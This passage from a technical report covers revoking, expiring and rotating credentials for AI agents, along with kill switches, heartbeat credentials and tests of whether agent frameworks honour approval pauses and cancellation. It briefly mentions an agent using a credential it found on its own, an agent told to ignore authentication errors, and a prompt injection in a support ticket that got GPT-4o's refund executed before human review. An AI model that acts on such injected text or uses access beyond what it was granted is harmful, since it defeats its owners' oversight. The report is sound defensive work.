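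Browser makers responded by delivering revocations in advance. Google's Chrome stopped making most online checks in 2012 and instead receives a short list of important revocations with its updates. Mozilla's Firefox uses CRLite, which compresses information about revoked certificates into files small enough for every browser to download. Both resemble status lists and can be out of date between downloads. The industry has also reduced its dependence on revocation by making certificates expire sooner. The maximum lifetime of a new website certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to fall to 47 by 2029.

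## Short lifetimes, heartbeats and rotation

A credential with an expiry time stops working without any message from the issuer. The verifier checks the expiry time against its own clock and refuses the credential once that time has passed, even if the issuer is offline or nobody has noticed a theft. The drawback is that legitimate holders have to keep renewing their credentials.

### How expiry limits a theft

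Suppose that a token lasts for a time T and a thief copies it at a random moment in its life. The time left is equally likely to be anything from zero to T, so the thief can use the token for:

*T ÷ 2 on average, and T at most*

A one-hour token therefore gives a thief 30 minutes on average. At the METR thief's rate of spending, that would cost about $600 instead of $600,000. A thief who copies data needs less time. If the copying takes five minutes, the chance that a stolen one-hour token lasts long enough is:

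*1 − 5/60 ≈ 92%*

With a 15-minute token the chance is 67%, and with a five-minute token it is practically zero. These figures underestimate the chance for a thief who can choose when to steal the token. A thief who watches an agent's log as it is written can take each token when it is new and use it for its full lifetime, whereas most of the tokens in last month's log are worthless.

A short token lifetime does not limit a thief who can also renew the token. A thief who finds the agent's refresh token beside its access token can keep getting new access tokens until the owner notices or the refresh token expires, which may take weeks.

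Even if an issuer cannot revoke an access token, it can refuse the next renewal. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) recommend refresh tokens partly because these let a provider stop issuing access tokens without having to make every access token revocable. After a revocation, access then lasts at most until the current access token expires. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest that agents use tokens lasting about five minutes, so that a revocation takes effect at the next attempt to renew.

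Expiry also does not stop work that an agent started earlier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that an agent may have used a token to create another token or start a queued job before the first token expired. The later steps of that job may never check the original token.

### Lifetimes in use

One hour is the most common default token lifetime. *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (Hardt, Ardizzione and colleagues, 2025) gives ranges for services that share data between research organisations, and the table compares these ranges with the settings of two cloud providers.

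| Credential | Default | Shortest and longest |
|---|---|---|
| AWS role credentials | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours |
| Google Cloud service account access token | 1 hour | 5 minutes to 12 hours |
| Token checked without contacting the issuer (Hardt and colleagues) | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 6 hours |
| Token checked with the issuer (Hardt and colleagues) | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 25 hours |
| Refresh token (Hardt and colleagues) | 30 days | 24 hours to 400 days |

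Hardt and colleagues chose these figures by consulting users and security staff and comparing commercial services. They did not measure thefts. An hour is usually long enough to log in and do something useful. Nobody can cancel a token that verifiers check offline, so the six-hour maximum matches the time that organisations typically take to respond to an incident. The recommendations do not cover delegation in several steps, which agents with sub-agents use, so operators of such agents can treat them only as a starting point.

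Galluzzo and Regenscheid also recommend limiting access tokens to one hour, but concede that a single threshold is hard to justify. They let agencies adjust the limit according to their other defences, such as the ability to revoke tokens or detect stolen ones. For refresh tokens that programs use, they recommend adding theft detection and registering the devices allowed to use them.

The cloud providers' upper limits are much longer, although both restrict their use. AWS caps a session at one hour if an agent used one role to obtain another. Google Cloud allows a service account token to last more than an hour only if the organisation's policy permits it for that account, according to *Method*, the reference page for requesting these tokens. Owners have reason to be careful with this exception, because Google Cloud says nobody can revoke these tokens, so a stolen 12-hour token would work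 for six hours on average.

Workload identities give programs short-lived credentials without storing a long-lived secret. In SPIFFE, a workload identity standard, the infrastructure confirms which program is running and issues it a certificate, which typically lasts an hour and renews automatically. A thief who copies the certificate and its key cannot renew them from another machine. South cautions that this works only where the organisation controls the infrastructure, so an outside service that cannot see where an agent runs has no basis for trusting its identity.

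Some tools add an expiry date to credentials that lack one. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, can create a Google service account key, track how long it should last, and then revoke it. This depends on Vault revoking the key on time, whereas a Google access token expires by itself. HashiCorp's *Vault GCP secrets Access Tokens 60 minute TTL* explains that Vault does not apply its own lifetime setting to those access tokens, so an owner who sets ten minutes in Vault still gets tokens that work for an hour.

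### The cost of renewal

Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. If 10,000 agents renew every five minutes, the issuer handles:

*10,000 ÷ 300 seconds ≈ 33 renewals a second*

With one-hour tokens the figure is about three. Even 33 is small compared with the thousands of checks a second an issuer may face when verifiers query it for every request, so load is rarely the main objection to five-minute tokens.

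The greater difficulty is that agents depend on the issuer being available. If an outage lasts longer than one token lifetime, every agent stops. For shorter outages, the share that stops depends on when agents renew. If each waits until its token expires, a five-minute outage stops all the agents with five-minute tokens and about 8% of those with one-hour tokens. If they renew halfway through a token's lifetime, an outage shorter than half the lifetime stops none of them. For five-minute tokens, renewing early doubles the load to about 67 renewals a second but protects against only two and a half minutes of downtime.

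An operator therefore has to weigh the risk of theft against the risk of an outage. Five-minute tokens may be worth an occasional interruption for an agent that can delete a production database, but they add little for one that only reads public documentation. A single agent can hold both kinds of permission. Surapani and colleagues favour giving each agent a permanent identity record and short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens, so that the record of what the agent did remains after its tokens expire.

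### Tokens that work for only one holder

A token is also less useful to a thief if it works only with a particular key or machine. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. The agent must prove it has the matching private key, either by signing each request or by using the key to open an encrypted connection to the service. The usual standards are DPoP for signed requests and mutual TLS for connections. Someone who copies the token from a log but lacks the private key cannot use it.

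Subramanian and Sengupta describe a version for agents in which the verifier sends a random string and the agent's wallet, what they call a separate program that holds the private key, signs it. The language model can request a proof but never sees the key, so a prompt injection cannot make it print the key.

Binding the agent's credential to a private key would have stopped the thief at METR from using it elsewhere. It would not have stopped someone with access to the server from asking the agent to make requests there, and this thief had added an SSH key for that purpose. Binding is also useless if the private key is in a file next to the token, because a thief can copy both. Keeping the key in protected hardware prevents copying, but malicious software on the machine can still use the hardware to sign.

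Hardt and colleagues note that binding may hinder delegation. In the first section's example, the coding agent could no longer hand its GitHub token to the sub-agent that writes tests, and the sub-agent would need its own. This requires issuing more tokens, but it lets the owner cut off one sub-agent without stopping the others.

Another way to protect refresh tokens is to make each one work only once. Each time an agent renews, the issuer returns a new refresh token and retires the old one. If a thief renews first, the agent's next attempt fails because its token is already used, and the issuer can revoke the whole series. Hardt and colleagues warn that this can also revoke tokens by mistake. Two sub-agents that share a refresh token would look like an owner and a thief, and so would an agent that retries because the issuer's reply was lost.

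### Tokens that run out after a number of uses

Time is a loose limit for a fast agent. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares tokens that expire after a time T with tokens that expire after n uses. If an agent performs v operations a second, the most it can do after its owner revokes the token is:

*v × T with a timed token, and n with a counted one*

The second limit caps the agent at n operations, regardless of speed. Once the agent has used them up, it must ask the issuer for more, and the issuer refuses. South recommends such limits in addition to expiry because they keep the damage predictable when a revocation arrives late.

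Parakhin, who works for the identity management company Okta, simulated an agent that performs 100 operations per unit of time. After revocation, the agent carried out 6,000 operations with a token that lasted 60 units, 500 when the issuer sent a notice that took five units to arrive, and 50 with a token limited to 50 uses. The simulation applied the formulas to an agent working at a constant speed, so it confirms the arithmetic but does not show how a real system would perform.

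Counted tokens had no advantage with slower agents. In a simulated bank with ten agents in a three-level delegation chain, the agents performed an average of 32 operations after revocation with counted tokens, 30 with timed ones and 15 when the issuer sent notices. A third scenario produced a 184-fold advantage over timed tokens, but the timed token lasted ten times as long as the simulation and so could never expire. A counted token is the tighter limit only when the agent is faster than:

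*n ÷ T*

A token limited to 50 uses and a one-hour lifetime allows an average of one operation every 72 seconds over the hour. The visitor to Amazon's decoy server took about one action every eight seconds, so it would have used up such a token in under seven minutes. A token limited only by time would have allowed it roughly 400 more actions in the rest of the hour.

Limiting the number of uses per credential also has the drawback of more frequent renewal. With a limit of 50 uses, 2% of operations need a renewal, and with a limit of ten, this rises to 10%. An outage at the issuer also stops a fast agent sooner than a slow one. An agent performing 100 operations a second would exhaust 50 uses and stop within half a second.

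The verifier must also count a token's uses, because a thief will not count them honestly. Multiple verifiers must share one count, because ten servers that each allow 50 uses and count separately would accept a copied token 500 times. Sharing the count means contacting a central record on every request, which removes much of the benefit of a token that verifiers can check by themselves.

Parakhin acknowledges that limiting the number of operations does not limit their effect, and that an attacker could choose the most damaging ones. A single command caused the damage at PocketOS. A use limit therefore helps most against harm that builds up with each request, such as model charges or the copying of records one at a time.

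### Heartbeats for a group of agents

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies expiry to a whole delegation chain. In its motivating example, a coding agent starts writing insecure code after sending out 50 sub-agents with one-hour tokens. The operator shuts the agent down, but the sub-agents can keep publishing its work for up to an hour. Deochake, who works for the security vendor SentinelOne, proposes credentials that are valid only together with a recent signed message from the parent agent, called a heartbeat. When the parent stops, it sends no more heartbeats, and the sub-agents' credentials soon stop working.

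The protocol has four steps:

1. The parent creates a key for the sub-agent and a credential containing a hash (a short fingerprint) that ties the sub-agent to the parent's heartbeat key. Verifiers store the public half of the heartbeat key in advance.
2. At fixed intervals, the parent combines its public heartbeat key with the number of the current interval, hashes the result and signs it. It sends this heartbeat, about 168 bytes long, to its sub-agents.
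3. When a sub-agent wants to act, the verifier sends it a random challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat, using its own private key.
4. The verifier checks that the heartbeat is recent by its own clock, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to that parent, and that the sub-agent's signature is genuine. It contacts nobody else.

Deochake proves that a sub-agent loses access within a fixed time:

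*W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε*

W_z is the longest time for which a sub-agent can still authenticate after its parent's revocation. W_max is the greatest age at which a verifier accepts a heartbeat, Δ_h is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the verifier's. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a heartbeat every ten seconds and clocks within a second of each other, the limit is:

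*30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds*

The sum includes the interval because the verifier counts whole intervals. It accepts a heartbeat from interval 100 until the end of interval 103, so a heartbeat sent at the start of interval 100 stays valid for 40 seconds.

### Tests of the heartbeat protocol

The measured times in the main tests were just within their limits, at 39.2 seconds for a limit of 40 and 7.8 seconds for a limit of 8. Two stress tests slightly exceeded the limit. In one, a verifier refused the lowest agent in a three-level chain after 8.16 seconds, against a limit of 8. In the other, the last of 50 sub-agents lost access after 9.04 seconds. Deochake counts both tests as passed and does not explain the excess. The intervals between the agents' attempts may account for it.

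The protocol also worked with agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. After Deochake stopped the parent of five agents, the five made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. An agent given a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but the verifier refused all ten of its calls. In a four-level group of 49 agents, all 48 below the top one lost access within 16 seconds, which was under the 20-second limit. The checks increased the time agents took to complete their tasks by 0.71%.

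Deochake describes the result as a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, comparing 40 seconds with the full life of a one-hour token. Against a five-minute token the improvement would be 7.5-fold, and a verifier that checks each token with the issuer could refuse a revoked token in under 40 seconds. Heartbeats have the advantage of working even when the verifier cannot reach the issuer.

### Clocks, keys and network failures

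The guarantee depends on accurate clocks. A verifier whose clock is ahead refuses agents early because their heartbeats look older than they are, while a clock 30 seconds behind extends the limit from 40 seconds to 70. Deochake's published algorithm rejects only old heartbeats, but the tested version also rejected any timestamped later than the verifier's own time, so a verifier whose clock is well behind would refuse healthy agents.

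It also depends on the parent's signing key staying secret. Anyone who steals the key can produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the owner must then tell every verifier to stop trusting the key, so revocation again depends on delivering a message. Deochake assumes that protected hardware holds the key so that nobody can copy it. But an attacker who controls the parent could use the hardware to sign heartbeats for future intervals and save them for later, unless the hardware checks the time itself.

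Cutting off a single sub-agent is less reliable than stopping the whole group. In Deochake's method, the parent stops sending heartbeats to that sub-agent. However, all the parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so a sibling could pass it on, and one of the suggested distribution methods has agents forward heartbeats to each other. A reliable method would need either heartbeats that name the sub-agent or a list of excluded sub-agents at the verifier.

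A healthy agent keeps working if a network failure cuts the verifier off from the issuer, because the verifier needs only its stored key and its clock. If the agent loses contact with its parent, however, it receives no more heartbeats, and the verifier refuses it after about 40 seconds, just as it would refuse a revoked agent. Deochake calls this "unacceptable for mission-critical workflows" but argues that refusing is the right default when a rogue agent could do irreversible harm.

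Occasional lost heartbeats matter much less than a complete outage. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost at random, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts, because an agent usually had to miss four in a row before it was refused. A real failure tends to block every message at once, and sending heartbeats by two routes helps only if the routes do not fail at the same time.

The parent can also send heartbeats in advance for use during an interruption, but each one delays revocation. Three extra heartbeats at ten-second intervals would increase the longest time sub-agents can keep working after the parent stops from 40 seconds to 70. Deochake says the owner can cancel the extra heartbeats by changing the heartbeat key, but the change will not reach a verifier that is cut off.

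Heartbeats in effect give credentials a very short lifetime that takes little computation or bandwidth to renew. The parent signs one message every ten seconds, however many sub-agents it has, and 1,000 sub-agents together need less than 17 kilobytes a second. The main obstacle is that every service has to add the check. The design doesn't help an agent whose model provider or code host accepts only an ordinary API key, and such keys need rotation.

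### Replacing a key without an outage

Rotation limits the life of a key that has no expiry date. If the owner replaces a key every 30 days, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. At METR's rate, that would cost about $428,000, so monthly rotation is a poor substitute for noticing the theft. It is more useful against keys that leaked long ago and nobody is looking for, such as the secrets from 2022 that GitGuardian found still working in 2026.

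In a planned rotation, the owner first looks for everything that uses the key. Usage records may show which machines send requests with it, and a search of code and settings files can find copies. The search is easier if each agent has its own key. The owner then creates a new key with the same permissions and stores it in a vault, where programs fetch it when needed. Each program has to switch from its own copy to the vault, but later rotations then require changing only one entry.

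The old and new keys both work during the changeover, so a program that has not switched yet keeps working. The owner watches for requests made with the old key and traces each one to its source. Before disabling the old key, the owner has to wait longer than the longest gap between uses. A week without requests does not show that an agent that prepares a monthly report has switched. An agent that read the old key when it started may also keep using that key until someone restarts the agent.

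The owner retires the old key only after this, an order that GitGuardian's article for The Hacker News sums up as "Revoke last, never first". Preferably, the owner first turns the key off with a reversible control, such as Anthropic's "Disable", and deletes it permanently later. The last step is to check that the key no longer works, for long enough to allow for servers that receive the change late.

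Keeping the old key active during a changeover is dangerous after a theft, because the thief can keep using it. One day of overlap would have cost METR about $28,600. The owner should therefore revoke the stolen key first, secure the machine so that the thief cannot read the replacement, and then install the new key, even though the agent stops in the meantime.

That interruption is shorter if programs already fetch their keys from a vault, because the owner can replace a key in one place instead of searching for copies during an emergency. An owner who cannot tolerate any interruption may be able to narrow the stolen key's permissions, or restrict it to the agent's own network address, while the replacement takes effect. This is safe only if the thief has no access to the agent's machine and the restriction takes effect quickly.

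### Automatic rotation and signing keys

Short-lived tokens make rotation routine. If an agent renews its token halfway through the token's life, the old and new tokens both work until the old one expires, and nobody has to decide when it is safe to disable the old one.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend automating the rotation of the keys that issuers use to sign tokens. They would limit each key's use to 30 days if a cloud provider shares it among customers, three months if it serves one customer, and a year if an agency runs its own system. They argue that automation applies the schedule consistently and reduces human error. This is reasonable, but they give no measurements of how many thefts or outages it prevents.

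Signing keys also need an overlap. Verifiers must have the new public key before the issuer signs anything with the new private key, and must keep the old one until the last token signed with it has expired. With one-hour tokens, that is at least an hour. If someone has stolen the old signing key, the issuer cannot wait that long, because the thief could forge tokens. When the issuer withdraws the key at once, every agent holding a token signed with it has to renew at the same time.

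Once a signing key is out of use, Galluzzo and Regenscheid require the issuer to destroy every copy, including backups. They also suggest watching for tokens that still refer to that key. Such a token may come from a misconfigured program or from someone who kept the key.

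## Kill switches for agents and the work they have delegated

Expiry and rotation end access on a schedule. If an agent is deleting files, or a supplier has just lost a set of tokens, the agent's owner has to end access immediately, and must first decide how much of it to cut off.

### How much to cut off

| Level | What else it interrupts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Any other program that uses a copy | The agent's other credentials, and tokens derived from this one |
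| One tool, such as deployment | Little, if the control applies to a single agent | Another tool that can do the same thing, such as a command line |
| One agent identity | Sub-agents that depend on it | Tokens it already holds, and keys it found elsewhere |
| A whole integration between a product and a service | Every customer's legitimate use of that connection | The product's connections to other services |
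| Every credential of a user | The person's own work and all their agents | Credentials that belong to an app or a project rather than the user |

A narrow measure interrupts less work, but the owner has to know which credential or tool is causing the harm. An owner who does not know yet has reason to choose a broader measure. Even a broad measure can miss a credential that the agent found on its own, as the agent at PocketOS did.

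An owner cannot revoke one agent's key without cutting off every other agent that shares it. If 20 agents call a model with the same key and one starts running up charges, the provider cannot tell them apart, so the owner can stop all 20 or none. Sharing also tends to lengthen the exposure window, because an owner who has to stop every agent is likely to spend longer looking for proof first.

A gateway can restore the narrow options even if a service issues only one key, provided that only the gateway holds it. Each agent identifies itself to the gateway with its own token. The gateway checks whether that agent may use the requested tool, adds the real key and forwards the request. To stop one agent, the owner changes one entry at the gateway. That agent's next request fails, while the key keeps working for the others. Because the agent never handles the key, it cannot print the key in a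 log or pass it to a sub-agent. Okta, which manages logins for companies, sells a gateway of this kind. According to Techzine, it controls agents' connections to tools, APIs and databases, and a vault rotates the credentials automatically.

A gateway can stop only the requests that pass through it, so an agent that finds another key on its machine can call the service directly. A company with several gateways also has to update all of them. In the tests of revocation messages described earlier, gateways that had lost their connection accepted every call. An attacker who breaks into a gateway could also take every key it holds.

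### Okta's three objects

Okta's kill switch for AI agents takes several steps, according to the company's support article *Understanding the Okta for AI Agents Kill Switch*, which was current in June 2026. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them as well. Other agents that rely on the same authorisation server presumably cannot renew their tokens either.

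The switch has no automatic triggers. Until Okta releases them, it advises customers who need a faster response to set up alerts in their security monitoring and keep a written procedure for staff. In an announcement about securing companies' agents, however, Okta says it can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent deviates from its mission. That may be accurate if revocation is fast once somebody requests it, but a customer who reads only the announcement could assume that software also decides when to revoke them.

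An example with invented figures shows what the manual steps cost. Suppose an alert takes two minutes to reach an administrator, who needs ten minutes to check it and three to disable the three objects. The agent renewed its one-hour token just before the end. It can act for:

*2 + 10 + 3 + 60 = 75 minutes*

An agent working at the pace of the one on Amazon's decoy server could take about 555 actions in that time. If the administrator also revokes the existing tokens and every verifier refuses them immediately, the total falls to 15 minutes, or about 111 actions.

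### GitHub's revocation by token type

GitHub gives owners of enterprise accounts more choice about what to cut off. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced tools for acting on credentials across a whole company. The owner can also block single sign-on (one company login for many services) for everybody else during an investigation. In June, GitHub (2026) added an option to cut off a single user. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* describes the August release, which lets an owner revoke all credentials of one type. If thieves have stolen personal access tokens, the owner can delete those and leave everyone's SSH keys working. Administrators of individual organisations have the same controls, and both groups can run them from a script.

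GitHub's documentation describes two actions owners can take. Removing a credential's single sign-on authorisation blocks it from the company's protected organisations but leaves it working elsewhere. Deleting the credential stops it working everywhere, but only companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts can do that. If an owner removes authorisation from a fine-grained token like the coding agent's, the user can assign the token to the organisation again, although the organisation may require approval. A thief who controls the user's account might be able to do the same.

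Neither action affects the tokens of installed GitHub Apps or of automated jobs. Deploy keys, which typically give a server access to one repository, also keep working unless somebody created them with a token that the owner deletes. A company that runs its agent as a GitHub App therefore has to suspend or uninstall the app, even after deleting every credential of the developer who set it up.

Deletion takes time because GitHub works through a company's members in batches. GitHub may also delete replacement tokens created before it finishes, so owners should wait until then to issue new ones. GitHub warns that acting on all members at once is likely to break automated systems, which could take months to restore. When an owner has identified one compromised account, GitHub recommends acting on that user alone.

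### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 two companies revoked the whole integration for Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and later took tokens from Drift's AWS environment. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports Google's investigation, which found that the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift, and Salesforce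 removed Drift from its app marketplace.

The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true number is probably between these figures, because the first may include organisations the attacker never reached and the second may omit affected companies that did not come forward.

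Revoking the whole integration was right, because the thief might have held any customer's token. Waiting for each customer to revoke its own would have required hundreds of organisations to hear the news, find the setting and act. But the revocation came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last one that Google could confirm, by which time the attacker had copied the data.

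The revocation of 20 August was also too narrow, because it covered only Drift's connection to Salesforce. On 9 August the attacker had used tokens from Drift's separate email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August, revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift. The email tokens may therefore have worked for eight days after the Salesforce revocation. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

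Revoking Drift's tokens could not cancel the other secrets the attacker obtained. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers had to search their own records for such secrets and replace each one. Many may have started late. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft urged customers in a 20 August notice to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens. A customer who followed that advice might have seen no reason to look for copied passwords until Google's public warning six days later. SecurityWeek reports that the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft resumed on 7 September.

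### Work that continues after the agent stops

Revocation, like expiry, may not stop work that an agent has already handed to other systems. Suppose the coding agent asks a cloud provider at 11 p.m. to deploy new code at midnight. At 11:30 the owner stops the agent's process and revokes its token. The provider's scheduler may still run the deployment at midnight, because it checked the token when it accepted the job and now uses its own permissions.

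A message may also be waiting in a queue for another program to read, or a service may have accepted an operation, such as a payment, that it will complete without rechecking the agent's authority. Heartbeat credentials do not cancel such work either.

Even an agent's own software may not stop completely. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. The tests used small programs without a language model, so that any failure would come from the framework. Khan checked whether each program's recorded action took place during a pause for human approval, after a cancellation or after a deadline. Where a framework had no timeout, Khan used one from the programming language.

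| Framework | Did another action run during an approval pause? | Did the action finish after cancellation? | Did the action finish after the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | It has no pause before an action | Yes | Yes, before it reported the timeout |

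The failures during approval pauses happen because frameworks run independent branches of a task at the same time, and a request for approval pauses only its own branch. An action in another branch can finish before a person can click "reject". Khan confirmed this by running 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later steps or placed behind the request did.

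Cancellation failed in the five Python frameworks when a tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution within the program. Each framework showed the run as cancelled but could not interrupt the thread. In three of the frameworks, Khan also tested tools written to allow interruption, and those stopped correctly. An operator who presses "cancel" usually cannot know whether a tool was written this way.

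Khan then let four language models plan tasks in LangGraph, with 300 runs each. In 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%), LangGraph carried out a consequential action while the run was paused for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these runs, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. This happened whenever a model requested the consequential action together with other calls.

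Khan chose the three tasks most likely to trigger the failure, so the 18% is not an estimate for ordinary use. In 431 turns from an independent benchmark, two models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. But this can change with the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two separate consequential steps, such as deploying code and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause the failure. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund together with harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs. In all 95, the refund went through before anyone could reject it.

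Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a program outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It holds an action until someone approves or rejects it, discards rejected actions, refuses duplicates, and blocks everything from a cancelled run. With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 planned runs produced an action during the pause, and each change took about a millisecond longer. Like any gateway, SoundGate has no effect on a tool that bypasses it. A gateway that also holds the credentials reduces that risk, because a tool that bypasses it has no credentials.

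### Withdrawing one delegation

Stopping one agent gets harder when several agents share a sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues describe authority passing from a user to an operator, an orchestrating agent, its sub-agents and finally a tool, but note that these delegations can branch and merge. In the running example, a second agent that prepares releases might use the same test-writing sub-agent as the coding agent. If the owner withdraws the coding agent's delegation, the test writer should keep working for the release agent.

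Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define precisely who should lose access. They draw the delegations as a network G, in which each arrow e represents one agent authorising another. Reach(G) is the set of agents that a trusted starting point, such as the owner, can reach by following valid arrows. After the owner withdraws e, the agents to cut off are:

*T(e) = reach(G) minus reach(G without e)*

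Suppose the owner has authorised the coding agent and the release agent. Both have authorised the test writer, which has authorised a search helper. Removing the arrow from the coding agent to the test writer leaves the test writer and the search helper reachable through the release agent, so T(e) is empty and nobody loses access. A "tree cascade", which disables the recipient of the withdrawn delegation and everything below it, would wrongly stop the test writer and the search helper.

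A revocation can also disable too little. If the search helper belongs to another company, and the test writer has no other source of authority, withdrawing that authority should disable both. A revocation that covers only the owner's systems would miss the helper.

A system that withdraws several delegations at once must calculate their combined effect. If the coding agent and the release agent both withdraw their delegations to the test writer, neither withdrawal alone cuts anyone off, because the other delegation remains. A system that calculates the two results separately and then combines them would revoke nobody, although the test writer and its helper no longer have any source of authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang found this kind of error in about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated withdrawals. They built the simulated networks to contain many shared agents, so the rate is weak evidence of how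 common the error would be in real companies, but an owner who revokes many delegations at once during an incident could encounter it.

They also ran workflows in LangGraph and recorded which agents delegated to which. In all 320 withdrawals where the affected agent had another valid source of authority, their method kept the agent running and a tree cascade stopped it. Cutting off only the initiating company's agents missed at least one agent in all 880 cases that crossed a company boundary. The researchers repeated each of 25 workflow setups 20 times, so the 320 cases probably represent only 16 different situations. They designed the workflows themselves, and their method follows directly from the definition of a correct result. The test therefore shows that the program works and that simpler rules fail, but not how often agents share sub-agents in practice.

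In VERA, each company signs its delegations and revocations, so another company can check the result without asking a central service. For a network of 1,000 agents, that check took about 0.23 seconds. The rule assumes that any one valid delegation is enough, so a company that requires two managers to approve an agent would need a different rule. VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations. A sub-agent that was offline when the owner revoked its ancestor may later present a stored permission that still looks valid. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes catching this by checking the agent's whole line of descent each time it tries to act.

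If the test writer uses the same GitHub token for both of its parents, GitHub cannot distinguish requests made for one from requests made for the other. The owner can record that the coding agent's delegation has ended, but the test writer could still use the token to finish the coding agent's work.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang address both that problem and queued work. They want to show that one source of authority, which they call a root, can no longer cause any new action, even while agents under other roots keep working. They call this state root-scoped quiescence.

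In the paper's main example, a remote worker serves roots A and B. Before the owner of A shuts A down, work under A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a service provider. The owner then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the message is still in the queue, and the worker can use it to turn the reservation into a real action. Deleting the worker would prevent this but would also stop valid work for B, while leaving it running could let A's authority remain in effect through it.

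The protocol deals with both risks in four steps:

1. A central ledger makes a cut. It retires the current version of A's authority, so nobody can issue or delegate anything more under it, and freezes the list of services and messages to account for.
2. The system finds all work that relies on A. If B alone is enough to authorise a piece of work, the worker can switch it to B after a fresh check, but cannot enlarge the task. Work that needs both A and B has to end.
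3. Each service installs a fence, a rule that refuses any new action under A's retired authority.
4. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence, and a verifier matches every message sent with exactly one outcome.

The revocation window at a service lasts from the cut until the service installs its fence. Suppose the ledger makes the cut at noon and the reservation service installs its fence 20 seconds later. If the worker uses the reservation 12 seconds after noon, the action counts as accepted, and the service must issue a receipt for it. If the worker tries 30 seconds after noon, the service refuses. The owner can see from the receipts what happened during the window.

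The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every listed service has a fence and has accounted for all work under A. "Not-Quiescent" means the evidence shows something still active, such as a message without an outcome. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, for instance because a service does not answer. Waiting does not change either of the last two verdicts to "Quiescent". If the reservation service offers no fence and no way to inspect its pending work, the verdict stays "Indeterminate" even if nothing happens for a week.

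Zhu and Wang tested a program that implements the protocol in 17 cases:

| Cases | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The worker acknowledged a cancellation, with no cut or fence | The late action went through |
| 1 | Cut without a fence | The late action went through; Not-Quiescent |
| 2 | Cut and fence | The service refused the late action; Quiescent |
| 2 | Cut and fence, then a restart or a process with outdated data | The service refused the late action; Quiescent |
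| 2 | A missing fence or a service that revealed nothing | Indeterminate |
| 2 | Unfinished work or a message in transit | Not-Quiescent |
| 1 | Work that B could authorise alone | It continued under B; Quiescent |
| 1 | Two actions accepted before the fence | Receipts accounted for both; Quiescent |
| 4 | Attempts to break the protocol's rules, such as reopening a finished message | The program refused them |

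The cases with and without a fence are the most informative. In both, the worker had scheduled the same action before the owner intervened, and it acknowledged the cancellation before attempting the action. Only the fence changed the outcome. Many owners would take the acknowledgement as proof that the work had stopped.

All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separately written checker produced the same results and rejected all 44 records that they had altered to hide a violation. However, everything ran on local software with simulated services, so the suite shows that the program follows the protocol in these cases, but not that a cloud provider or a queue could supply the fences and reports it needs.

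The proof that the verifier never wrongly declares "Quiescent" is conditional too. It assumes that the list of services is complete, that every action passes through a fence, that services report honestly, and that the system has recorded which root authorises each piece of work. The proof would not cover an agent that used a forgotten API key to reach an unlisted service. "Quiescent" also does not mean that anyone has reversed the actions accepted before the fences. And the proof does not guarantee that the verifier will ever declare "Quiescent", since a single unreachable service can delay the verdict indefinitely.

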